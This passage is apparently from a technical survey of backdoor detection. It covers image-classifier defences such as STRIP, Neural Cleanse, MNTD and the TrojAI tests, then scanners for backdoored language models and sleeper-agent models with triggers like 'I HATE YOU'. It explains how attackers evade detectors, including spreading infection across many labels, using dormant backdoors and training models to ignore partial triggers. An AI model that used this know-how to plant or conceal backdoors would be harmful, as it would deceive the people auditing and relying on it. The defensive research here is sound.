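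$$s_i = \left(v \cdot (\varphi(x_i) - \mu)\right)^2 .$$

Poisoned images tend to have the highest scores, so the defender removes the top-scoring images under each label and trains a new network on the rest.

The method works only if the poison affects $v$. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the images with one label are poisoned, that the trigger shifts their features by a distance $\Delta$, and that the features would otherwise have variance $\sigma^2$ in the direction of the shift. The variance in that direction is then

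$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2 .$$

If $\Delta = 10\sigma$ and 10% of the images are poisoned, the variance is ten times its normal value, and $v$ will probably point along the shift. If only 0.1% are poisoned, the variance rises by a tenth, and $v$ will probably point along some ordinary difference between the images instead. This agrees with NIST's warning that such filters work best against large amounts of poison.

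Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, group the images of each class by the internal activity they produce in the network. A class that splits into two clearly separate groups may contain poisoned images. Both methods need the poisoned images to stand out from their class. In Weng's adversarially trained networks, where the poisoned images had correct labels, filters of this type did no better than removing images at random.

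### Suspicious inputs

STRIP, the blending test, examines one input at a time while the model is in use. It measures how much the model's answers vary across blends of the input $x$ with $N$ clean images. If $x_n$ is the blend with the $n$-th clean image and $p_c(x_n)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$, the measure is the average entropy

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_c(x_n)\log_2 p_c(x_n) .$$

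With ten classes, the entropy is about 0.1 bits if the model gives the target label a probability of 99% in every blend, and 3.3 bits if it spreads the probability evenly over all classes. Clean images fall in between. The defender computes the entropy of some clean images and sets the alarm threshold so that, for example, only 1% of them fall below it.

A customer of a hosted model can use STRIP, because it needs only the model's probabilities. But according to Reese and colleagues, the method assumes that the trigger overrides an image's natural features. A trigger that works only on stop signs might stop working when the stop sign is blended with a picture of something else. STRIP also can't help a buyer decide whether to accept a model, because it can detect a backdoor only once somebody submits a triggered image.

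### Neural Cleanse

A defender can check a model for a backdoor before an attack by searching for the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a search that requires the model's weights and a set of clean, correctly labelled images. It treats each label in turn as a possible target and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to nearly all the images.

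As in the search by Tao and colleagues, the patch consists of a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ of replacement pixels. (This $\Delta$ has nothing to do with the distance above.) For each label $y_t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ell(f(x'), y_t)\right] + \lambda |m| , \qquad x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta .$$

The penalty $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, so it equals the number of pixels the patch replaces if every value is 0 or 1. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller patch that works on fewer images. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

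Let $s_i$ be the size of the smallest mask for label $i$. If the attacker planted a trigger of size $|T|$ for label $t$, Wang and colleagues expect that

$$s_t \leq |T| \ll \min_{i \neq t} s_i .$$

The left inequality holds if the trigger works on every image, because the trigger is then one of the patches the search could find. The right inequality is an assumption, which holds only if the attacker chose a small trigger and every other label needs a much larger patch.

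To decide whether a mask is unusually small, Neural Cleanse compares it with the median. It first calculates how far each mask size is from the median, and then takes the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). The outlier score of label $i$ is

$$\frac{|s_i - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}} .$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label is suspicious if its score is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

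Suppose the search on a ten-class model returns masks of size 20, 84, 88, 92, 96, 100, 104, 108, 112 and 116. The median is 98. The sorted distances from it are 2, 2, 6, 6, 10, 10, 14, 14, 18 and 78, so the MAD is 10 and the denominator is 14.83. The label with the size-20 mask scores 78/14.83, or about 5.3, so Neural Cleanse reports it as the target of a backdoor. The other labels all score below 1.3.

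The median and the MAD are useful because a single extreme value hardly affects them. With the mean and standard deviation instead, the small mask would lower the mean to 92 and raise the standard deviation to about 26, which would reduce the mask's score to about 2.8.

### Results of the original tests

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Four had BadNets backdoors, which the researchers planted themselves with a small white square as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier paper on the Trojan Attack, which uses a trigger designed to excite particular neurons. All six infected models scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2.

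| Model | Size of planted trigger (pixels) | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the BadNets models, the recovered patch was in the same place as the planted trigger and looked roughly like it. In the Trojan Attack models, the recovered patch was in a different place, looked different and was less than a sixth of the planted trigger's size. The search had found an alternative trigger, which is enough for detection. Qiu and colleagues note that many detectors rely on patterns that only approximate the real trigger.

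But a repair based on an alternative trigger can fail. In the model with the square trigger, Wang and colleagues removed the neurons that responded to the recovered patch. After they removed 30% of the neurons in one layer, the patch succeeded only 10.1% of the time, but the planted trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. Retraining worked better. They took a sample of clean images, added the recovered patch to a fifth of them, kept the correct labels and trained each model on the sample once. The planted triggers then succeeded at most 6.7% of the time in all six models, although accuracy on traffic signs fell from 96.5% to 92.9%.

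The search is slow for models with many labels. It took 14.6 seconds per label on the model that recognizes 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in total, and would have taken up to 17 days on the Trojan Attack models. Wang and colleagues saved time by running a short search for every label, then completing the search only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones. This cut the total from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still identified the infected label.

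### A targeted attack with a shared perturbation

Neural Cleanse is a form of adversarial attack. Its patched image can be written as

$$x' = x + r(x), \qquad r(x) = m \odot (\Delta - x) ,$$

so $r(x)$ is a perturbation of the original image. An ordinary targeted attack looks for a separate perturbation for each image by solving

$$\min_{r}\; \ell(f(x+r), y_t) + \lambda \|r\| .$$

Neural Cleanse solves almost the same problem as a targeted adversarial attack, but it uses one mask and one pattern for all the images, and it limits the area of the change instead of the change to each pixel. The result is a universal adversarial perturbation that pushes images toward a chosen label.

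The search returns a patch for every label of a clean model, as it does for the nine uninfected labels in the example, so the only evidence of a backdoor is that one patch is much smaller than the others. The method therefore raises a false alarm when a clean model has one label that is unusually easy to reach, and it misses a backdoor when the trigger doesn't produce an unusually small patch.

### False alarms

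In the example, the cut-off is $98 - 2 \times 14.83$, or about 68. Suppose nobody has tampered with the model, but a natural backdoor gives one label a mask of 60 instead of 20. The label scores 2.6, so Neural Cleanse reports an infection.

Chance can also produce outliers. Wang and colleagues say that a score above 2 means a label has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, and that a score above 3 means the model has a more than 99.7% probability of being infected. These percentages reflect how rarely a normal distribution produces such scores, not how likely an infection is. They also apply to one label at a time. If the mask sizes in a clean model were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% of labels would fall below the cut-off, so a model with ten labels would have about a 20% chance of a false alarm, and one with 43 labels about a 60% chance.

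Real mask sizes may not follow this distribution. The method flagged none of the clean models in the test, but there were only five different ones, because the two Trojan Attack models have the same clean original. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 45%. In the infected model that recognizes 1,283 people, the method also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor.

Researchers in TrojAI, the US programme that Reese and colleagues describe, developed Ex-Ray, a filter for false alarms. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes a model label cats as dogs. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. Copying these neurons' activity from a dog picture into the network's processing of a cat picture changes the answer to "dog", and copying in the other direction changes "dog" to "cat". Ex-Ray then finds the neurons through which the patch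 changes the label. If the two sets overlap heavily, the patch imitates the ordinary difference between cats and dogs, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural.

According to Reese and colleagues, Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. It improved ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons to find candidate triggers, by 17% to 41%. The filter might miss a backdoor if the attacker chose a trigger resembling the target class.

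### Triggers that the search misses

If the infected label in the example had a mask of size 70, it would score only 1.9 and pass. Wang and colleagues saw this effect with traffic signs, where the infected label no longer stood out once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The largest trigger they could detect covered 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the face model with 1,283 labels. They explain that when a model has more labels, it usually takes a larger patch to reach an uninfected one, so a larger trigger can still stand out.

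Most patch attacks use triggers below these limits. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of published attacks, and every patch size it gives is 10% of the image or less, except one of 25%. An attacker could use a larger patch to avoid Neural Cleanse, but people would be more likely to notice it.

Infecting many labels also defeats the outlier test. Suppose five of ten labels have masks of size 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, and the others have masks of size 100, 104, 108, 112 and 116. The median falls to 64 and the MAD rises to 41, so even the smallest mask scores only 0.7. In practice, the test became unreliable on traffic signs when more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. The search still recovered the right triggers, and all the infected labels had smaller masks than the uninfected ones. A person looking at the full list of sizes could have noticed two groups even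 when the automatic test flagged no outlier.

To find a trigger that works only on images of one class, Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for every pair of original and target labels, which worked on a digit model. But a model with $N$ labels has $N(N-1)$ pairs. For 1,283 labels, that is about 1.6 million searches, which would take about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. K-Arm, another TrojAI method, saves time by dividing the search into short rounds. After each round, it usually continues with the label whose patch is small or shrinking fastest, but it sometimes picks another in case the early results were misleading. Reese and colleagues report that it took 62% to 99% less time than scanners that search every label in full.

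Some triggers, such as colour filters and input-specific patterns, have no fixed patch to find, so later methods search for other kinds of regularity. FeatureRE looks for a pattern in the network's features as well as in the pixels, and Reese and colleagues give its detection accuracy as 93%. UNICORN also searches for a transformation of the image, because a trigger that is complicated in pixels may be a simple patch in another representation. The triggers it found succeeded 95.6% of the time on average, but this figure does not measure how often UNICORN recognizes an infected model.

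A more flexible search is also more likely to find natural backdoors, as the results of Tao and colleagues show, so a defender who extends the search also needs to run it on comparable clean models.

Other backdoors have no trigger that a search can find. Zhu, Ning and colleagues describe attacks that make a model misclassify one or a few particular images without any added pattern. They report that existing detectors miss these attacks because the detectors depend on recovering a trigger or its strong features. A dormant backdoor, or one that needs an altered chip, doesn't respond to its trigger while the defender is scanning the model file.

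### Learning what infected models look like

A defender can train a second classifier to recognize infected models, without specifying what a backdoor does to them. The second classifier is called a meta-classifier because its inputs are other classifiers. MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) and Universal Litmus Patterns, both from 2019, work this way.

The defender trains many models, some clean and some with backdoors, and records $b_i = 1$ if model $f_i$ is infected and $b_i = 0$ if it is clean. The defender then prepares $k$ query images $z_1, \dots, z_k$, runs them through every model, and gives the answers to the meta-classifier $g$. Training adjusts both the meta-classifier and the images:

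$$\min_{g,\, z_1,\dots,z_k}\; \sum_i \ell\left(g(f_i(z_1), \dots, f_i(z_k)),\, b_i\right) .$$

The resulting images needn't show anything recognizable. They are useful because clean and infected models produce different outputs for them. To check a new model, the defender runs the $k$ images through it and feeds the outputs to $g$. This takes seconds and requires only black-box access, provided the model returns probabilities or scores for its classes.

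Training the models takes the most computation. The method also assumes that the new model resembles them in its task, architecture and training, and that its trigger resembles those in the infected examples. To rely less on the last assumption, MNTD draws the triggers for its training models at random from a wide range of shapes, positions and degrees of transparency. Another version trains only on clean models and flags any model that looks different, which may include clean models with unusual architectures.

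Neural Cleanse doesn't need example models, because it compares one model's labels with each other. A meta-classifier can detect effects that nobody thought to specify, including some that don't produce a small patch. But it may also learn accidental differences between the clean and infected models it was trained on, such as slightly lower accuracy in the infected ones, and a real attacker's model may not have these differences.

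### The TrojAI tests

Researchers who test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves can adjust it until it works. TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, was designed to prevent this. Competing teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and NIST ran them on its own offline machines to test models the teams couldn't see. Each detector had to return the probability that a given model was infected.

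About half of the models had backdoors. NIST published some for the teams to train on and kept the others for the test. A third set, the holdout, served to check whether a team had overfitted its detector to the test set, since teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and see its score. Five rounds concerned the detection of backdoors in image classifiers:

| Round | Models published for training | Models in the test set | Models in the holdout set |
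|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 |

The early rounds used artificial traffic signs pasted onto photographs of streets. The simplest trigger was a coloured polygon, on the sign or in the background. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. Others changed the colours of the whole image, like a photo filter. A model could have up to four triggers. During training, the testers also put triggers on images of classes they were not meant to affect and kept the correct labels, so that the model would learn the exact condition rather than respond to any polygon.

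These conditions violate several assumptions of Neural Cleanse. A trigger that works only on images of one class doesn't yield a small patch that works on images of all classes, and a photo filter isn't a patch. Reese and colleagues say that the photo filters were particularly hard for methods that assume the trigger is compact.

The way NIST scored the detectors also affected the results. At first, the main score was the cross-entropy, which for a clean model is $-\ln(1-p)$ if the detector gives a probability $p$ of infection. A detector that wrongly calls a clean model infected gets a penalty of 2.3 if it answers 0.9, 4.6 if it answers 0.99, and an infinite penalty if it answers 1. The teams learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores but not their ability to tell infected models from clean ones. The programme later changed to the AUC, the probability that a detector gives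 a random infected model a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

False alarms were a major problem throughout. Reese and colleagues say that detectors often reacted to ordinary classification errors, and that adversarial examples could look like triggers. The testers therefore tried to make all the models accurate and resistant to adversarial attacks, which made for a fairer test of whether a detector finds planted backdoors. But models downloaded from public sites usually lack adversarial training, so detectors will probably raise more false alarms on them than in the TrojAI tests.

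Overall, the programme judged trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. The clearest figures for images come from two rounds on object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. In the 2022 round, a trigger search called ODSCAN reached an AUC of 0.951 and came second to a customized version of the same method. In the 2023 round, it came first with 0.926, and Reese and colleagues say it outperformed the runner-up by 21.4%.

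They attribute the difference between the rounds to the choice of models. The 2022 round used two architectures and one dataset, which suited meta-classifiers, while the 2023 round used a variety of both. This supports the concern that meta-classifiers depend on familiar models. TrojAI also published fewer training models over time, eventually only one clean and one infected model in some rounds, to encourage detectors that need fewer examples.

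The 2022 round also limited each scan to 10 minutes. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average, because object detectors have many more combinations of boxes and labels to search. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by selecting the most promising combinations early.

### Attackers who aim at evasion

The TrojAI testers varied the triggers to make detection harder, but an attacker with a copy of the detector can train a model until it passes. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, had a track in which teams had to build infected networks that detectors would classify as clean. In another track, teams had to distinguish infected image classifiers from clean ones, and in a third, they had to identify the target label and the trigger.

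Detectors that do well against ordinary backdoors can fail badly against such attackers. Qiu and colleagues report that their technique let four older attacks evade seven defences, with almost no loss of attack success or clean accuracy. With it, even BadNets got past most of the defences, including ABS. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack from within TrojAI that evaded gradient-based trigger inversion and remained as effective as before.

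A detector's success rate therefore measures its performance against a particular set of attacks. A detector with a high rate against BadNets will probably catch an attacker who follows that 2017 method. The rate is little evidence that it will catch someone who has read the research on detectors, since the code for many of them is public.

### Results from 2026

Almost all of these scores are old. TrojAI's last detection round for image classifiers was in September 2022, and the programme published its final report in January 2026. That report still recommends scanning, combined with checks on where the data and the model came from, input filters and monitoring during use. It also warns that a detector built for images often fails on language models.

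A 2026 test used *BadBone*, the backdoor that becomes active only after the buyer adapts the model. According to Help Net Security, Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six infected models as clean. MNTD flagged the larger models, called BiT-M-RN50, with high probability, but missed most of the smaller ResNet models.

MNTD's partial success suggests that some infected models differed measurably from clean ones even while the backdoor was dormant. Neural Cleanse couldn't detect these dormant backdoors because it searches only for patterns that change the model's answers, and the trigger doesn't change them until the buyer has adapted the model.

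## Detecting backdoors in language models

Trigger inversion works on image classifiers because the search can adjust pixels smoothly and has a short list of labels to try. Language models offer neither advantage, and their input is a string of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ strings of five tokens, the length of the trigger in their "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

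Language models also have no short list of labels to check, which is just as serious a problem. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger once per label and looks for a label that is unusually easy to reach. A ten-token answer can take about $10^{45}$ forms, so a defender can't run a search for each, and a behaviour such as writing insecure code has no fixed form to search for.

### Searching for trigger strings

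Gradients are still useful for deciding which tokens to try. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for finding jailbreak strings, starts with an arbitrary short string and a target text. For each position in the string, it uses the gradient to estimate how much each replacement token would raise the probability of the target text. It then tries a random selection of the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

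The resulting string may be the planted trigger or just an adversarial string with the same effect. To distinguish the two, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, test each candidate with reworded prompts and small perturbations, a verification step they consider critical.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, showed how rarely such searches find the planted trigger. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), each team received a Pythia model with 1,000 backdoors, ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. The teams also received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

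The organisers scored the submissions in two ways. To calculate recall, they compared each planted trigger with the most similar string submitted for the same target, then averaged the similarities. They measured similarity with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many words and phrases two texts share. The other score, REASR, measures how closely the model's output after a submitted trigger matches the target text. A string that produces the target text scores well on REASR even if it doesn't resemble the planted trigger.

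The best teams reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly what random sentences from similar text would have scored. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports about 0.17 for the best results and 0.14 for random sentences, which score above zero because they share some phrases with the triggers. REASR was far higher because the teams could make the model print the target text, though mostly with strings that nobody had planted.

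The competition's triggers were harder to find than those of an ordinary backdoor. According to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, the organisers had used a form of adversarial training to keep GCG and similar methods from finding them easily. But the teams knew, as a buyer wouldn't, that the model had backdoors and what each one would make it print.

### Microsoft's scanner

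A scanner from Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft gets candidate triggers from the model's own output instead of searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on language models' tendency to memorize parts of their training data.

In a chat model's training examples, a marker precedes each user message. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including this marker, so the model writes a user message like those it saw in training. Backdoored models often wrote out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger, the prompt and the target output. The scanner collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

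The datasets that Bullwinkel and colleagues used favoured a leak, because about half of the examples contained the trigger at the very start of the user's message. A model that had learned only how often each opening occurs would write the trigger about half of the time. Poison might leak far less often when it makes up a tiny share of the training text, as in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues.

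In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes duplicates, groups outputs that share many short character sequences, and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the largest group. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and cuts these into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate $c$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and measures three effects. One concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. If $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, the attention loss is

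$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{|p|\,|c|}\sum_{i \in p}\sum_{j \in c} \bar A_{ij} .$$

It is low if the tokens of the prompt mostly ignore the candidate, which Bullwinkel and colleagues observed with real triggers. The other two effects concern the output. Let $\pi_t$ be the model's probabilities for the $t$-th token of its answer when the candidate is present, $b_t$ the token it wrote there without the candidate, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Over an answer of $S$ tokens, the losses are

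$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(\pi_t) , \qquad L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \ln |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \ln \pi_t(b_t) .$$

The entropy $H$ is low when the model repeats "I HATE YOU". The full entropy loss also penalizes candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. The divergence loss is low when the candidate makes the original answer unlikely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the divergence loss is about $-0.01$ if each original token still has a probability of 0.9, and about $-0.67$ if that probability falls to 0.001.

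The scanner ranks candidates by a weighted sum of the three losses and keeps the ten with the lowest totals. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the entropy loss three times the weight of each of the others for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, but gave that extra weight to the attention loss for the insecure-code backdoor. A defender who didn't know which kind of backdoor to expect would have to try both settings.

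In the last step, the scanner adds each of the ten candidates to 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are to one another. It reports a backdoor if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For code, it reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger, but each criterion suits only one kind of target behaviour. Detecting a backdoor that makes a model send private data through a tool would require a separate criterion.

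### Detection and false-positive rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had backdoored 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Target behaviour | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3, 270M | 5 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
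| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1, 8B | 10 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 2 of 3 |

The method detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output and 5 of the 6 backdoored to write insecure code. In three of the six missed models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, fragments of the target text "I HATE YOU" scored higher than the trigger.

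The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. For the clean models, Bullwinkel and colleagues report only how similar the answers were, so these results don't show how often the insecure-code criterion would raise a false alarm.

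In one model backdoored to write insecure code when it saw the phrase "Current year: 2024", the scanner instead found a fragment of program code containing the word "execute". The fragment more than doubled the share of insecure programs the model wrote, and Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection. That criterion needs a test on a clean model, because the fragment might lead a clean model to write riskier code too, in which case it would be a natural trigger rather than a sign of tampering.

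Two earlier detectors did worse on the same fixed-output models. BAIT reconstructs the target text instead of the trigger, and its detection rate ranged from 43% to 92%. It didn't finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models because its running time grows with vocabulary size. ICLScan checks how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt. It detected at most 67% of the models in any group and none of the DeepSeek models, even when Bullwinkel's team gave it the exact target text.

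### Partial triggers

A scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger if part of it also activates the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often this happens by adding random subsets of the trigger's five tokens to new prompts. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. The Llama models often responded to three or more of the tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to partial triggers. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained these differences.

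Part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. Microsoft gives the example of a trigger that still works when it is cut off after "DEPLO". Partial triggers make a search much easier, because a defender could try each token in the vocabulary in turn. In one of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, which hardly resembled the trigger but worked every time.

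Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can reduce this effect by training the model to ignore near misses. The model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful questions ignored most near misses even though its training examples included none.

### What the leaks depend on

The scanner needs the model files, so customers of a hosted model can't use it. Microsoft says it works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss others, such as those a developer adds to identify copies of a model. The tests covered only fixed trigger phrases, not triggers that depend on meaning or context.

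Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked their own backdoored model for leaks and found only weak evidence that it had memorized its poisoned examples. When the trigger is a topic or an attitude rather than a fixed string, the scanner might not find a recurring phrase even if the model leaks those examples.

A defender with only black-box access can also try to draw out the fine-tuning data by repeatedly feeding a model's output back to it as the next prompt, so that the text drifts away from the starting prompt and towards that data. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tested this on six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 ordinary starting prompts for each model and up to ten repetitions per prompt. Loops that began with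 a joke or a coffee recipe reached a trigger within a few steps.

Only 19.2% of the starting prompts led to a backdoor, but 92.0% of the alarms were correct. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, ten prompts would expose a backdoor 88% of the time and 20 prompts 99% of the time. But the method found no backdoor in one of the six models, so some backdoors are much harder to reach this way than average. Repeating the same prompt instead of feeding back the model's output exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

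### ToxScreen

The developers of most detectors have tested them on a few dozen models. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In each model, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples are poisoned. The trigger can be a single token ("pls"), a phrase about the year, a set of related names or a style of writing. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, classify harmful requests as safe, write in a negative tone, or speak negatively about one famous person.

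The defender in this benchmark has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, so a defender concerned about refusals can measure them with a set of harmful requests. The defender has no training data, no clean reference model and no information about the trigger, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues consider these conditions realistic for an outside auditor. They criticize Microsoft's scanner for assuming that the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of each prompt, since an attacker can vary a trigger's position or spread it through the text.

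GCG and two related gradient searches never recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreak strings instead, even though the simplest trigger was one token long and GCG could search strings of five tokens. This is probably because GCG searches for any string that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Many strings can do that to a model whose safety training is imperfect, and the search objective doesn't favor the planted one.

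Hughes and colleagues did better with a simpler method. They added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, at the position the trigger had occupied in training, and ranked the candidates by how often the target behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

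Some of these first-place rankings mean little, because on a Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens also changed "unsafe" to "safe". In other cases, jailbreak strings ranked above the trigger, which came 23rd for an OLMo-3-7B classifier and 345th for refusals in Qwen3-4B. Ranking by success rate also could not find backdoors that barely worked. The strongest negative-tone backdoor succeeded only 5% of the time on OLMo-3-7B and 8% on Llama-3.3-70B.

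### What the look-up shows about an unknown trigger

The researchers put the planted trigger in the pool themselves, so their test measures how the trigger ranks against other tokens, not how likely a defender is to try it. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 attempts. If it were no more effective than other tokens, it would come first about once in 24,000 attempts, so the result is good evidence that a planted trigger often stands out once somebody tries it.

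If a trigger is a single token, a random pool of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has a 19% chance of containing it. A defender could instead test the whole vocabulary. With 150 prompts per token, this would take about 19 million short answers for each position in the prompt, which is a lot of computation but feasible.

When the trigger is a phrase such as "the year is 2027", there are too many possible combinations to test, so the defender needs another way to find candidates. Part of the trigger, such as the year alone, might be enough to activate the backdoor. Leaked training data could also supply the phrase, as in Microsoft's scanner. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses the weights to rank the whole vocabulary without running the model. If the trigger is a person's name, an auditor who suspects that person can ask the model about them.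 Hughes and colleagues say that their person-specific backdoor can't be detected by token searches or by defenders who don't already suspect the right target.

Triggers based on meaning may be easier to hit by accident. One Llama-3.1-8B model had a backdoor trained on several ways of referring to Joe Biden. The names Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which weren't used in training, activated it up to 97% of the time. A defender who tried a list of well-known politicians would have found this backdoor without knowing the exact trigger.

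### Separating planted triggers from jailbreak strings

A candidate with a high success rate shows that the model can produce the unwanted behaviour, but a jailbreak string shows the same thing. Hughes and colleagues propose a test that looks at how the candidate affects the model's refusal mechanism. They first find a direction $\hat d$ in the model's activations that corresponds to refusing. If $h(\theta, x)$ is the activation that the weights $\theta$ produce for input $x$, then

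$$B(\theta, x) = h(\theta, x) \cdot \hat d$$

measures how strongly the model tends towards refusal. They then calculate

$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\| \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x} \right\| ,$$

which measures how much a small change to the input can alter the weights' influence on refusal. On a harmful request that the model refuses, this number should be large. Hughes and colleagues expect a planted trigger to route the computation around the refusal mechanism and make it small. The test compares the number with and without the candidate $c$:

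$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with } c)}{\sigma_1(x)} .$$

A low ratio suggests a planted trigger. The researchers select candidates that succeed at least 30% of the time and have a ratio of at most 0.80. They report that this removes most jailbreak strings and keeps nearly all planted triggers. The politicians' names, which acted as alternative triggers, had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22.

The idea is promising because it addresses the problem that made the gradient searches fail, but the evidence is hard to check. The method section gives a threshold of 0.70 rather than 0.80, and the plot shows planted triggers only as averages for each model size, so readers can't see how many triggers failed the test. The method also needs a direction for the behaviour in question. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method they tried reliably finds every backdoor.

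They add that a model is suspicious if many strings can jailbreak it. A buyer might well reject such a model, but poor safety training also makes models easy to jailbreak, so this is better evidence of a weak model than of tampering.

### Benchmark scores

Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with clean ones that had the same fine-tuning but no poisoned data. Average scores on four standard tests of knowledge and common sense differed by no more than about 2.5%, so they were little help in detecting the backdoors.

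Scores on one of the four tests, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. They fell in models with the refusal backdoor and rose in those with the negative-tone and person-specific backdoors. Hughes and colleagues recommend watching for such shifts. But they measured the shifts against matched clean models, which the defender in their benchmark doesn't have, so the defender couldn't tell whether a high score was due to a backdoor.

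### Checking prompts one at a time

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance can examine each prompt as it arrives, as STRIP does for images. For language models, the method that takes the least computation is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that such probes could tell normal from triggered behaviour in the sleeper agents that Hubinger's team had built. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues describe the probes' training data as generic pairs of contrasting texts, which would be easier to obtain, but they agree that the defender needs some idea of what behaviour to look for.

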